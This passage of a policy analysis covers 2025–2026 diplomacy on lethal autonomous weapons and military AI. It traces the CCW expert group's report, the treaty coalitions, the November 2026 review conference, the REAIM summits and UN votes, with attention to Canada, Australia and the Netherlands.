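The adopted text also refers to humanitarian law in places where earlier versions referred to international law as a whole. This gives human rights law a smaller role, which matters most if police or border guards use such weapons outside a war.

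The American and Turkish argument about legal accuracy deserves some weight. A state that has not joined Additional Protocol I has reason to fear that lawyers will later quote a sentence with "must" as proof that it accepted a rule, and Turkey made a formal statement to prevent that. But Portugal had pointed out that the group was not writing a treaty or codifying law, so delegations had room to be flexible. The group could have listed predictability and traceability as good practice and stated that they were not legal duties. The United States had itself backed a paper of voluntary good practices in 2022. The decision to drop the words altogether suggests that the objection went beyond their legal status.

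Turkey, which exports drones, also said in its statement that nothing in the report should oblige anyone to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. Canada, the Netherlands and Australia need access to some of that information from their suppliers, and they will have to get it by contract.

### Australia and Canada in the drafting

Forty-nine countries spoke at the March 2026 session, and Australia and Canada were among the more active. In the last week, both mainly helped the chair finish the text. After the revised draft came out on 3 September, Australia called it a firm basis for consensus, said it would use that evening's closed meeting to comment further on the role of people, and urged others to propose only essential changes. Canada said it could have suggested amendments but accepted the text as it stood.

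Supporting the 2026 draft was a significant step for Australia and Canada. In 2022 both had joined the United States in proposing voluntary practices on the basis that existing law was enough. The 2026 draft combined prohibitions with a requirement of human control, and it still contained the paragraph on predictability that was deleted the next day. This suggests that Australia and Canada could accept a stronger text than the United States could. The text was not binding, however, so agreeing to it committed them to little. Because the last negotiation was closed, there is no public record of whether either country resisted the deletions.

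The draft includes ideas that Canada and Australia had raised earlier. The December version called for human judgement and control throughout a weapon's life, through legal review, testing, training and instructions, much as Australia had proposed in 2019. It also called for measures against biased data and automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too readily. Canada had submitted a working paper on bias in algorithms. Other governments had raised the same subjects, so the resemblance is only modest evidence of influence.

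Canada and Australia also worked outside the negotiating room. In March, Canada's defence department and SIPRI briefed delegates on responsible procurement of military AI. Australia, the Netherlands and four other countries helped pay for ten delegates to attend the last session. In den Bosch hoped the delegates would consider bringing their countries into the convention.

### What the Netherlands gained and lost

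In den Bosch called the set of elements "a monumental result", but stressed that it did not match any delegation's preferences and that work would continue. Austria's delegate said the outcome was well below expectations, with important paragraphs deleted, though the shared understanding was "no minor feat". Austria did not want another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate.

Compared with the group's earlier record, in den Bosch had a good case. In 2022 the experts could agree only to "intensify" their consideration of each other's proposals. Four years later they agreed on which weapons they were discussing, on prohibitions and on a requirement of control, even though Russia was still at war in Ukraine and the United States had come to oppose putting "human" before "control". Austria was right about the quality of what remained, because a government could accept the report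 and change very little in its armed forces. The eleven guiding principles of 2019 had the same weakness.

The Netherlands got the two-tier structure it had backed in 2022, and even the American delegate considered that element well addressed. The chair decided which proposals went into each new draft, and he could restore a passage, as he did with predictability in June. He used these powers to shape almost everything the delegations discussed for three years, but he could not protect a passage from a state prepared to withhold consensus on the last night.

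Chairing the talks also brought the Netherlands credit. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced the agreement himself and mentioned that the Netherlands had helped shape it as chair. Britain praised the chair's leadership, and China thanked him. Such trust is useful to a country that wants to bring rival powers together on other military uses of AI.

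As chair, in den Bosch could not openly fight for Dutch preferences while asking everyone else to give up theirs. The wording the group settled on does not include the Dutch phrase "meaningful human control". Dutch ministers agreed in 2022 to make explainable AI the basis of their policy, but the report the group adopted does not mention explainability. The Dutch defence ministry can still demand explainable software from its suppliers, but it cannot cite the UN text in support.

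## Coalitions for and against negotiating a treaty

The GGE's September 2026 report gave states an agreed set of elements and left them to decide whether to use it to negotiate a treaty. Their positions on that question do not follow the usual alliances. Belgium and New Zealand, both close partners of the United States, want binding rules, which the United States and Russia have resisted. Canada, Australia and the Netherlands have kept some distance from the campaign for a treaty, for different reasons.

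### From rival papers to draft articles

In 2022, when Australia and Canada backed the American list of voluntary good practices, the Netherlands and six other European states proposed the two-tier approach. The seven wanted to outlaw weapons that operate entirely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate other autonomous weapons so that people keep enough control over them.

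A year later the American-led group had moved much closer to this. In 2023 Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea, Britain and the United States submitted draft articles on autonomous weapons to the GGE that in effect had two tiers. They proposed to prohibit weapons that nobody can use lawfully, including any designed to attack civilians, and to require that users can anticipate and control a weapon's effects as far as the law demands. For other weapons they listed precautions, such as limits on the types of target, the area and the duration of an attack.

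However, the sponsors derived the articles from existing humanitarian law and did not propose negotiating a treaty. The Europeans used human control as their test, which is easier to apply. A drone that picks its own targets anywhere in a province, with no way to call it back, would fail that test at once. Under the draft articles, reviewers would first have to show that its users could not anticipate or control its effects, though they might well succeed.

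By 2023 all three countries had endorsed texts that prohibited some autonomous weapons and restricted others. The larger disagreement was about whether such a text should ever be legally binding.

### Counting the supporters

Brazil collected the names of states that wanted to negotiate, and at the September 2025 session it read out a statement on behalf of 42 countries that called the chair's rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, kept a tally from then on. Its *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) gives a total of 76.

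| Date | What the number covers | States |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Brazil's joint statement to the GGE | 42 |
| November 2025 | The same statement as a working paper for the annual meeting | 44 |
| End of 2025 | Everyone who had joined either version | 46 |
| March 2026 | The running total after 26 more countries spoke up, alone or through a group | 72 |
| August–September 2026 | Brazil's updated joint statement | 47 |
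| 4 September 2026 | The running total | 76, of which 70 are CCW parties |

The counts of 47 and 76 countries come from the same weeks. Only 47 countries signed the last joint statement, while the 76 includes countries that spoke for themselves or through the African Group, whose members support a binding instrument. Seventy of the 128 parties is about 55 per cent, a modest majority.

These states also endorsed a better text than the final one, because they were referring to versions under discussion between May 2025 and 31 August 2026, before the last-night deletions. Brazil, Norway and Ireland complained about the deletions in September but still called the report a sufficient starting point, so the deletions do not seem to have driven away the campaign's leaders.

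Campaigners quote two other figures that are easy to confuse with the 76. Automated Decision Research counts 130 states that support a legally binding instrument in general, not all of them CCW parties. Jurist reported that midway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. Because "open to" is a broad category, the 98 is a weaker guide than the 70 to which states would vote for a mandate.

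Support for a legal instrument is lower among the governments that speak most often. Automated Decision Research found that, of the 26 countries that spoke at least five times in the March 2026 session, 13 supported one, eight did not and five had not declared a position. Australia and Canada were among the 26.

Canada had still not supported negotiations in July 2026, when Martin urged Ottawa to do so. Canada and Australia both accepted the chair's draft in September, but joining the campaign would have been a much bigger step for either government.

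The Dutch position is harder to read from lists because the Netherlands, as a chair seeking consensus, can hardly campaign for one outcome. In 2022 the cabinet accepted a ban as its goal, provided that the states developing such weapons joined. Its disarmament ambassador repeated part of this at the UN in 2025. The Netherlands' *UNGA 1C80* acknowledges the military need for autonomous capabilities and calls for clear, technology-neutral measures where current law does not suffice. It adds that such measures would also help industry, which needs to know what it may build.

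### The coalition for staying in Geneva

Australia also led a coalition, but over the forum for talks rather than the treaty itself. In May 2025 the UN held informal consultations on autonomous weapons in New York, open to countries outside the CCW. Australian diplomat Sean Minehan read a statement for 21 states, which the Australian Mission to the United Nations published under the title *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). The states warned that a process outside the GGE would take the world "backwards rather than forwards". They argued that the GGE had the military, technical and legal experts, that observers could already take part, and that only this group could produce something all states might accept.

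Canada signed, along with Britain, Japan, Poland and South Korea, which had all sponsored the 2023 draft articles. Finland, France, Germany and Sweden, which had proposed the two-tier approach with the Netherlands, also signed. The forum therefore brought together governments that had backed rival papers three years earlier. The United States did not sign, and neither did the Netherlands, whose ambassador was briefing the meeting as chair of the GGE.

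The statement did not oppose a binding treaty as such. But a government that insists on negotiating in the CCW also accepts its consensus rule, under which Russia or the United States is likely to block a treaty. Canada had already called the CCW the appropriate forum in its *General exchange of views* (2019). In October 2025 Global Affairs Canada (2025) said it was encouraged by the GGE's progress but "concerned by procedural blockages" in the convention. Canada proposed no way around the blockages other than continuing to take part.

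### Competing plans for a mandate

The GGE's mandate ended with its report, so the review conference in November had to agree on a new one or let the talks lapse. At a preparatory committee the week after the GGE finished, neither Canada nor Australia spoke in the general debate or the debate on autonomous weapons, according to the transcripts in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026). In den Bosch presented the report as outgoing chair. The EU, speaking for the Netherlands among others, promised to build on the outcome but did not mention negotiations, presumably because its members disagreed about them.

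The states that did speak wanted roughly four things:

| Wanted from the review conference | Examples | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations on binding rules | Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama, the Philippines | More discussion will not settle what is left |
| Negotiations that could also produce guidelines | Norway, Switzerland | A mix of binding and other measures is useful, with a binding instrument as the aim |
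| More expert work towards common rules | India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States | The hard legal and technical questions need more time |
| A forum for discussion | Russia | Existing law is enough |

France was somewhere between the second row and the third. It could accept a mandate to negotiate but would settle for whatever commanded consensus.

The American delegation wanted the work to run for several years, with more sessions, subgroups for particular legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how each country applies the law. It said one of the subjects that needed more time was when a modified weapon requires a new review, a question negotiators had removed from the text in September. Canada, the Netherlands and Australia would all benefit from an answer, because suppliers regularly update the weapons these countries buy.

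The representative of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) mocked the idea of carrying on as before. He described the old mandate with a dozen synonyms for "finished", from "concluded" to "consummated", and finally called it an ex-mandate. Panama objected on financial grounds and wanted to cut the group's meetings to five days a year if the parties merely renewed the old mandate.

Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore wrote a working paper that set out options possible within the CCW without recommending any. New Zealand, Ireland and Brazil thanked them but rejected one of the options, a simple extension.

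In October Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama submitted a plan of their own. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that it provided for 25 days of negotiations in 2027, spread over three sessions, and a draft protocol by the end of that year. The GGE had met for ten days a year, so the plan called for two and a half times as many. It left the prohibitions to the negotiators, who were to start from the agreed elements.

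On 23 October, the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the conference committee, proposed a slower timetable. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028, ending with a draft protocol. The total of 30 days was the same as the GGE had used for its report. Stop Killer Robots wanted a strict one-year limit instead. In August, it had urged states to support a protocol and reminded them of a procedural way forward if consensus failed (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

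None of the three countries was among the seven sponsors or the four states that wrote the options paper. The Netherlands had a good reason to stay out while its ambassador was trying to keep everyone's trust, but Canada and Australia had no such role.

### The review conference of November 2026

The conference ran from Monday 16 November into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. A dispute over procedure delayed it from the start, when Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. Russia had long objected to statements by observers, and diplomats had expected it to challenge the EU's right to speak, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026).

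Schialer's plan for a protocol by 2028 nevertheless won the support of a clear majority early in the week, and a dozen states wanted the one-year deadline. The majority then gave ground step by step. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording:

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
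| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that mainly specifies and codifies existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol, and later an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions |
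| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The parties adopted the last version, which gives the GGE two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The group will also recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to Jurist.

Løvold publishes with Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and relied partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but other reports support the main points. On Friday afternoon, Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) reported that Russia was holding up the talks. The Associated Press described the same softened outcome in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). In Løvold's account, Russia made the final objections, reportedly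 because its head of delegation had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States had weakened the text earlier in the week.

In September the American delegation spoke of the work needed "to develop an instrument", so the final wording is close to what Washington was willing to accept two months earlier. Russia moved further, since it had wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion and has now agreed to a group that must produce a text.

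The verb "elaborate" is weaker than "negotiate", but perhaps by less than the campaigners fear. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states adopted that convention in 2024. A mandate for an "instrument" has also led to a binding agreement. In 2002 the CCW parties told an expert group to negotiate an instrument on explosive remnants of war, and a year later they adopted a binding protocol. However, the cybercrime committee's mandate named a convention, and the committee could decide by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. The new GGE has neither advantage, and any one state can block both the text and the decision to make it binding.

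Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that others would see it less favourably. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, also defended it. The ICRC regretted it, and Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, accused the parties of putting off the problem for two more years. The result is a small advance on the 2023 mandate. The experts then had to agree on the parts of an instrument, and now they have to produce the instrument itself.

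There is no public record of what Canada, Australia and the Netherlands argued behind closed doors, and neither Løvold nor ABC News mentions any of them in describing the final bargaining. The outcome was acceptable to all three. It keeps the work in the CCW, as Australia and Canada had asked in 2025. The Dutch government did not get the ban it has sought since 2022, but the GGE will still work from a text that the Dutch ambassador drafted.

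### Singapore's objection and the answers to it

In September, Singapore, which had only recently joined the CCW, argued against negotiating a treaty without Russia and the United States. Its delegate told the preparatory committee that many would consider a binding instrument the gold standard, but that a premature one would not meet that standard. According to the UN's machine transcript, the delegate said a treaty would "hardly be considered effective" if the states with significant capabilities in autonomous weapons stayed out. Singapore preferred a mandate to work through the legal, operational and technical questions in more detail.

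This argument matters particularly to middle powers such as Canada, the Netherlands and Australia, which buy their most advanced weapons from the United States, a country that would probably not join a ban. If they joined, they might have to give up weapons that both their main ally and their most likely adversaries kept. Dutch ministers raised a milder form of this objection in 2022, when they set the condition that the states developing such weapons should join the ban.

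Supporters of a treaty gave several replies during the same debates:

- Austria feared a patchwork of national interpretations that would undermine the law.
- New Zealand thought a binding instrument would set common standards and last.
- The Philippines argued that autonomous weapons concern everyone and that the great military powers should not dominate the discussion.
- Norway and the ICRC held that negotiators could settle the open questions, so these were no reason to wait.

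Only the first two bear on Singapore's point, and only indirectly, since they amount to the view that rules can be worth having among the states that accept them. For example, a treaty could define for its members when a software update requires a new legal review, regardless of what the United States does. Dutch and Australian reviewers who now choose their own error rates would have a common standard.

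A treaty would also change how members buy weapons. A Canadian official who asks an American company for event logs can currently drop the demand if the company refuses. If a treaty required the logs, the official could not lawfully sign a contract without them, and the company would know that refusing meant losing the sale. This would put more pressure on the supplier if enough customers had to follow the same rule. A single small buyer with strict rules would more likely go without the weapon than get the logs.

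The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions provides some evidence for this. The United States never joined, but in 2016 Textron, the last American company making cluster bombs, stopped production, citing falling orders and the political climate. Its customers included Saudi Arabia, which was also outside the treaty, so the treaty cannot fully explain the decision.

### What the mine ban did without the great powers

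The best-known attempt to go ahead without the big powers is the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, and Canada led it. In May 1996 the CCW parties, deciding by consensus, had tightened their rules on mines but not banned them. Canada then started a separate process outside the CCW, and other governments helped to run it:

1. In October 1996 Canada hosted about 50 governments that already favoured a ban.
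2. At the end of the meeting the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them back to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a treaty that did not yet exist.
3. Austria wrote a draft, and governments discussed it during 1997 in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels.
4. In September 1997 they negotiated the final text in Oslo, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote. The United States came and asked for exceptions, above all for mines in Korea. The others refused, and Washington did not sign.
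5. In December, 122 states signed in Ottawa.

In the Ottawa process, a government had to endorse the aim of a complete ban on anti-personnel mines before it could take part fully in the Oslo negotiations, where no state could veto the text. Australia had preferred to negotiate in the UN's Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, but it signed the treaty in Ottawa, as did the Netherlands.

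Singapore's objection was a strong one then too. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Singapore have all stayed out. But the treaty had some effect on outsiders. The legal trade in these mines almost disappeared, and members destroyed more than 50 million of them. American forces hardly used any for the next 25 years, although Washington kept a stockpile and in 2024 agreed to send mines to Ukraine, which was a member. The treaty did far less to restrain Russia, which has laid large numbers of mines in Ukraine since 2022.

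In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines, because they feared a Russian attack. This is the best recent evidence for Singapore's position. A ban can hold for decades among states that feel safe and then lose members where an armed neighbour never joined. Oceans separate Canada and Australia from most threats, while the Netherlands is committed to defending the NATO allies that left.

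Mines were also an easier case for at least three reasons. Anyone can recognise a mine, but two drones that look identical may run different software, so a ban on certain autonomous weapons would be much harder to check. A 1996 ICRC study, written with the help of soldiers, found that mines had little military value, and many generals agreed. That would be hard to argue about autonomous drones after the war in Ukraine. Finally, most of Canada's allies supported the mine ban. Of NATO's members in 1997, only the United States and Turkey did not sign, and Turkey joined a few years later. On autonomous weapons, Britain, Germany, France and Poland joined Canada in 2025 in opposing a process outside the GGE.

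However, a treaty on the two-tier model would require less of its members than the 1997 mine ban did, and it would have less effect on the battlefield. Members of the mine ban had to destroy a weapon they already owned, while a treaty of the kind the Dutch want would mostly regulate weapons that governments have yet to buy.

### Ways out of the consensus rule

Article 8 of the CCW offers a partial way around a veto. Any party can propose a new protocol, and if a majority of the parties agree, the UN must convene a conference on it. Panama raised this possibility in September, and the State of Palestine called for such a conference if the review conference failed to agree a mandate. A majority of the 128 parties is 65, so the 70 that want negotiations could call one.

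But the states that declared support for negotiations have not promised to pursue them over other states' objections. The conference would also have to adopt a protocol the same way states adopted the convention in 1980, by consensus. Under Article 8, Russia could not block a negotiation, but it could probably still block the adoption of a protocol.

The remaining choice is to negotiate elsewhere, either through the General Assembly or in a separate conference, as states did on landmines in 1997. Løvold thinks that states serious about binding rules now have to do this. Paul Hannon, a veteran of the campaign against landmines, agreed in a comment on Løvold's article, writing that the CCW had achieved nothing of substance since 1995. That is too harsh, since the parties added the protocol on explosive remnants of war in 2003, but they have not added another since.

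Even some supporters of a treaty oppose moving the talks to another forum. South Africa, which favours a clear negotiating mandate, warned the preparatory committee that separate forums would deepen the divisions. Russia called other forums counterproductive, and India and South Korea also warned against fragmentation. Some of these governments may simply want to keep the protection of the consensus rule, but South Africa has less reason to, so its concern is harder to dismiss.

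Events after the cluster munitions treaty support this concern. After Norway led that treaty outside the CCW in 2008, the CCW parties tried to agree on a weaker protocol for the countries that had stayed out, including the United States, Russia and China, which held most of the world's cluster munitions. In 2011 about 50 states, many of them members of the stronger treaty, refused to accept the protocol because it would have made some use of these weapons look legitimate. Their refusal protected the stronger norm but left the largest owners with no new rules.

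If the treaty's supporters did leave to negotiate elsewhere, Canada would be a plausible host. It has hosted negotiations like this before, it says it wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and hosting a conference requires no frontier AI. But it would have to go back on the statement it signed with Australia in 2025, during a trade dispute with the country most likely to object. The Netherlands has more freedom to act now that its ambassador's term as chair has ended. It could join the seven states that asked for negotiations without waiting for Washington, but its own condition about the developing states is a reason to give the GGE until 2028.

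## The military AI summits and the UN General Assembly

At the review conference in November 2026, one delegation could strike out a word that most of the others wanted. Middle powers have also worked in forums where one government cannot block a text. At the REAIM summits on military AI, the host government drafts a closing document and consults others on it, and each government then decides whether to endorse it. In the UN General Assembly, each of the 193 member states has one vote and the majority decides. Neither kind of text is binding, however. Governments endorse a summit document as a political commitment, and the Assembly's resolutions on these subjects are recommendations.

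### From The Hague to Seoul

The Netherlands hosted the first summit in The Hague in February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. The summit aimed to put military AI on political agendas, according to Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, a report for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. In the closing document, the Call to Action, governments affirmed in general terms that people remain responsible for the use of military AI and invited one another to write national frameworks, strategies and principles. A government with no policy could easily endorse it, since it only had to consider writing one. More than 50 governments endorsed it, including the United States and China, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a research school in Singapore.

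South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul in September 2024. In the months before it, the organisers held consultations in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi, Santiago and online, and the South Korean drafters used the results in the Blueprint for Action. More than 60 states endorsed the Blueprint, including the United States but not China. They agreed on principles such as compliance with international law and safeguards against malfunctions, and agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

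| Summit | Host | Document | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Netherlands, with South Korea | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | South Korea, with partners | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Spain | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, 45 since | No | No |

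### What states agreed in A Coruña

Spain postponed the third summit from September 2025 and held it on 4 and 5 February 2026. It wanted practical steps this time, and the Pathways to Action, published by REAIM (2026), is the most specific of the three documents. Its main requests to governments are to:

- review the legality of weapons, means and methods of warfare that use AI
- test systems for defined uses, and write testing into doctrine and procurement
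- train operators and commanders, with a familiarisation phase before operational use
- keep audit trails and report incidents throughout a system's life
- assess risks before deployment, and again as the system or its surroundings change
- name a national contact, such as a Chief Responsible AI Officer
- exchange information on policies and review methods, as far as national security allows

Governments agreed to "conduct" legal reviews and "maintain" audit trails, but only to "consider" risk assessments and "encourage" the naming of a contact. Even the legal reviews need only be consistent with a state's existing obligations, so a government that is not party to Additional Protocol I takes on no new ones.

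For countries that buy their weapons, the document is in some ways more useful than the report that the GGE adopted seven months later. It covers decision-support software, which the GGE report does not. Endorsing states agreed that such software should support human judgement, not replace it, and that the right amount of human involvement depends partly on how well trained and how tired people are. The document also mentions traceability and explainability, which the GGE's negotiators deleted from their text in September.

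Several arms exporters have endorsed the document, including France, Germany, Britain, South Korea and Turkey. A Dutch official buying a Turkish drone could remind the seller that Turkey's government supports audit trails. But the governments agreed to keep such records, not to show them to customers. The United States has not endorsed the document.

### Why many governments held back

On the closing day, 35 of the 85 states that attended endorsed the declaration, as Waldersee reported for Reuters in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Canada and the Netherlands were among them. The total was 40 three weeks later, and the list in Spain's foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* now has 45 states, including Australia. That is fewer than endorsed either earlier document. Horowitz and Kahn note in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that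 the American and Chinese delegations were much smaller than in Seoul.

Delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments wary of signing joint agreements. RSIS mentions the dispute over Greenland in the weeks before the summit. Afina, who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies, even non-binding ones.

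Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are missing from the Spanish list, although they co-sponsored the Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI at the UN two months earlier. Their reasons are not on the list, but all four border Russia and had already decided to leave the mine ban treaty, so they may well be reluctant to sign anything that looks like a limit on their weapons.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a "prisoner's dilemma", in which both sides would be safer if both held back, but each does better by going ahead, whatever the other does. The comparison suits a ban on a useful weapon. It is less convincing for the Pathways to Action, because an army that tests its targeting software and records its mistakes usually ends up with better software. But this takes time, and a force that wants new models in service within 30 days of their release,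 as the Pentagon does, would struggle to test each one properly and retrain its operators.

Other reasons were more mundane. Afina attended all five of the further regional consultations that the organisers held in 2025 and recorded why governments had not endorsed the first two documents. Some had no national policy yet and wanted one before signing. Some first saw the Seoul text at the summit itself, too late to get approval at home. In a few countries, different ministries received separate invitations and disagreed about who was responsible. Others thought the initiative too Western, or preferred to discuss the subject at the UN. Many of the governments that had not endorsed the Blueprint kept coming to the consultations, so not signing does not prove that a government opposed the project.

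### The global commission

The Netherlands also set up the Global Commission on REAIM, an independent body of experts from different fields, and gave it two years to write recommendations. South Korea launched the commission's report, *Responsible by Design*, at a UN Security Council debate in September 2025. Its title refers to building legal and ethical requirements into a system from the first plans. A country that buys finished weapons can do this only through its specifications, or by joining a project early, as Australia did with Ghost Shark.

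RSIS found that the Pathways to Action included two of the commission's five main recommendations. The General Assembly has since taken small steps on two of the others.

| Recommendation | What states have done |
|---|---|
| Base military AI on ethical principles and international law | Included in the Pathways to Action |
| Adopt national policies that keep people responsible throughout a system's life | Included in the Pathways to Action |
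| Agree a binding rule that people keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | No binding rule; a non-binding UN resolution in 2025 on AI in nuclear command systems |
| Set up a permanent forum for dialogue | Not in the Pathways to Action; a UN committee voted for a "structured dialogue" in October 2026 |
| Create a central network of experts | Not adopted; the Pathways to Action suggests regional centres and directories of contacts |

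The two recommendations that governments accepted were the least demanding. NATO had put lawfulness and responsibility in its principles in 2021, so most of the European endorsers were already committed to both. In the summit document, governments only "take note" of the commission's report, wording diplomats use when they don't want to endorse something. *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit*, from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, which published the report, generously describes this reference as a direct contribution to policy. The Dutch defence ministry has at least begun to study how to carry out the recommendations.

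The nuclear recommendation was the least likely to be adopted. The governments in A Coruña dropped even the Blueprint's sentence on nuclear weapons. Some Latin American governments had objected to it, fearing it would make nuclear weapons seem legitimate, and nuclear-armed states don't want conditions on their arsenals. The 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command passed the UN's disarmament committee by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists the United States, Russia, Britain and France among the opponents. None of the three middle powers voted against the resolution.

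### Votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly has separate resolutions on autonomous weapons and on military AI in general. Austria leads the texts on autonomous weapons, and the Netherlands and South Korea lead those on military AI. Both sets go first to the First Committee, in which every member state sits, and then to the full Assembly for a final vote.

| Date | Subject | For | Against | Abstained | Main provision |
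|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 152 | 4 | 11 | Report on states' views |
| 2 December 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 166 | 3 | 15 | Consultations in New York |
| 1 December 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Finish the GGE's set of elements "with a view to future negotiations" |
| 1 December 2025 | Military AI | 167 | 5 | 5 | Three-day exchange in Geneva |
| 29 October 2026 (committee) | Autonomous weapons | 163 | 5 | 9 | Advance to negotiations on an instrument |

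The Assembly also adopted its first resolution on military AI in December 2024, which asked the UN secretary-general to collect governments' views. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the First Committee approved the third such resolution on 30 October 2026, with 171 states in favour. It provides for the "structured dialogue".

Canada, the Netherlands and Australia voted for the resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, none of the three voted against or abstained on either the autonomous weapons resolution or the military AI resolution, according to Bruun and colleagues. All three co-sponsored the military AI resolution that year, but none appears among the main sponsors of the autonomous weapons resolution. In October 2026, Russia, the United States, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against the autonomous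 weapons resolution. Nine states abstained, but Løvold does not name them.

These votes put the three countries publicly at odds with Washington, which voted for both resolutions in 2024 and against both in 2025. They have been more careful about opposing Washington in the Geneva talks, where much of the bargaining happens behind closed doors. Disagreeing with an ally is easier in New York, because a vote among more than 160 others attracts little attention and has no immediate consequences.

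The 163 votes of October 2026 also overstate support for a treaty. By September, only 76 states had said they were ready to negotiate from the GGE's text. The resolution calls for "negotiations on an instrument", which could be a set of voluntary guidelines, so a government could vote for it without supporting a ban.

### Three days in Geneva

The Dutch and South Korean resolutions have advanced in small steps, each dependent on the one before. When the secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for views on military AI, 31 member states replied, compared with 73 on autonomous weapons the year before. Bruun and colleagues conclude that governments have more developed positions on autonomous weapons. Guterres's report in June 2025 recommended a dedicated process on military AI, open to all. The Assembly then arranged an informal exchange in Geneva, where many diplomats already knew the subject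 from the GGE.

UN members met from 15 to 17 June 2026 to discuss military AI. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls it the first such meeting under UN auspices. Experts explained how armed forces use AI, including Maven, which American forces had used to help find targets in Iran that spring. Many participants feared that faster decisions would leave less time for judgement and so cause escalation and civilian deaths. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia rejected anything binding, and the meeting reached no consensus, though most participants thought more talks would be useful.

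The United States did not attend the Geneva meeting, so it could not answer questions about Maven, the US system used as an example. This matters to Canada and the Netherlands because NATO also uses Maven. Their diplomats could discuss its risks with Kenya or Pakistan, but they can get test results only from the US government or Palantir.

*AI in the Military Domain* (2026), by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), suggests that the exchange could be the start of a single, more permanent UN forum, but predicts difficulties because so many initiatives already exist and the great powers are reluctant to join. The October resolution is a step toward such a forum, but a dialogue, like the exchange, cannot adopt rules unless the Assembly gives it that task.

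### Whether a summit has changed a national procedure

The best evidence that the summits have had domestic effects comes from the 2025 consultations. Officials told Afina that the first two summit documents had informed national policies, strategies and Article 36 legal reviews. African participants reported that many strategies on their continent dated from 2024 and 2025, and attributed this to the 2024 consultations.

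This evidence has weaknesses. Afina does not name the governments or the procedures they changed, so readers cannot compare the old procedures with the new ones. South Korea and Spain, two of the summit hosts, paid for the study, and officials at a meeting organised by the hosts are likely to be polite about the summits. Several states also said they could endorse the documents because they already had a national policy, so in those countries the policy probably led to the endorsement rather than the reverse.

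In the three countries themselves, the record is thin:

- In the Netherlands, officials updated the defence ministry's draft AI strategy after the 2023 summit. This is the clearest case, but the Netherlands was the host, and a domestic inquiry also led to changes.
- In Canada, the AI strategy came before the Seoul summit, and there is no public sign that Canada changed it afterwards.
- In Australia, the defence department published its AI policy a month after A Coruña, but officials had probably written most of it before the summit. Its Accountable Officers look after individual systems and are not the national contact that the Pathways to Action suggests.

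Voluntary texts can change procedures. Norway and Argentina led work on the Safe Schools Declaration of 2015, under which states agree to keep their forces from using schools for military purposes. Denmark and New Zealand have since added protection for schools to their military manuals. But that request was narrow, and anyone can check a manual for it. It is much harder to check whether a ministry has "promoted" robust testing, and the Pathways to Action does not require governments to report what they have done.

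### Carrying on without the great powers

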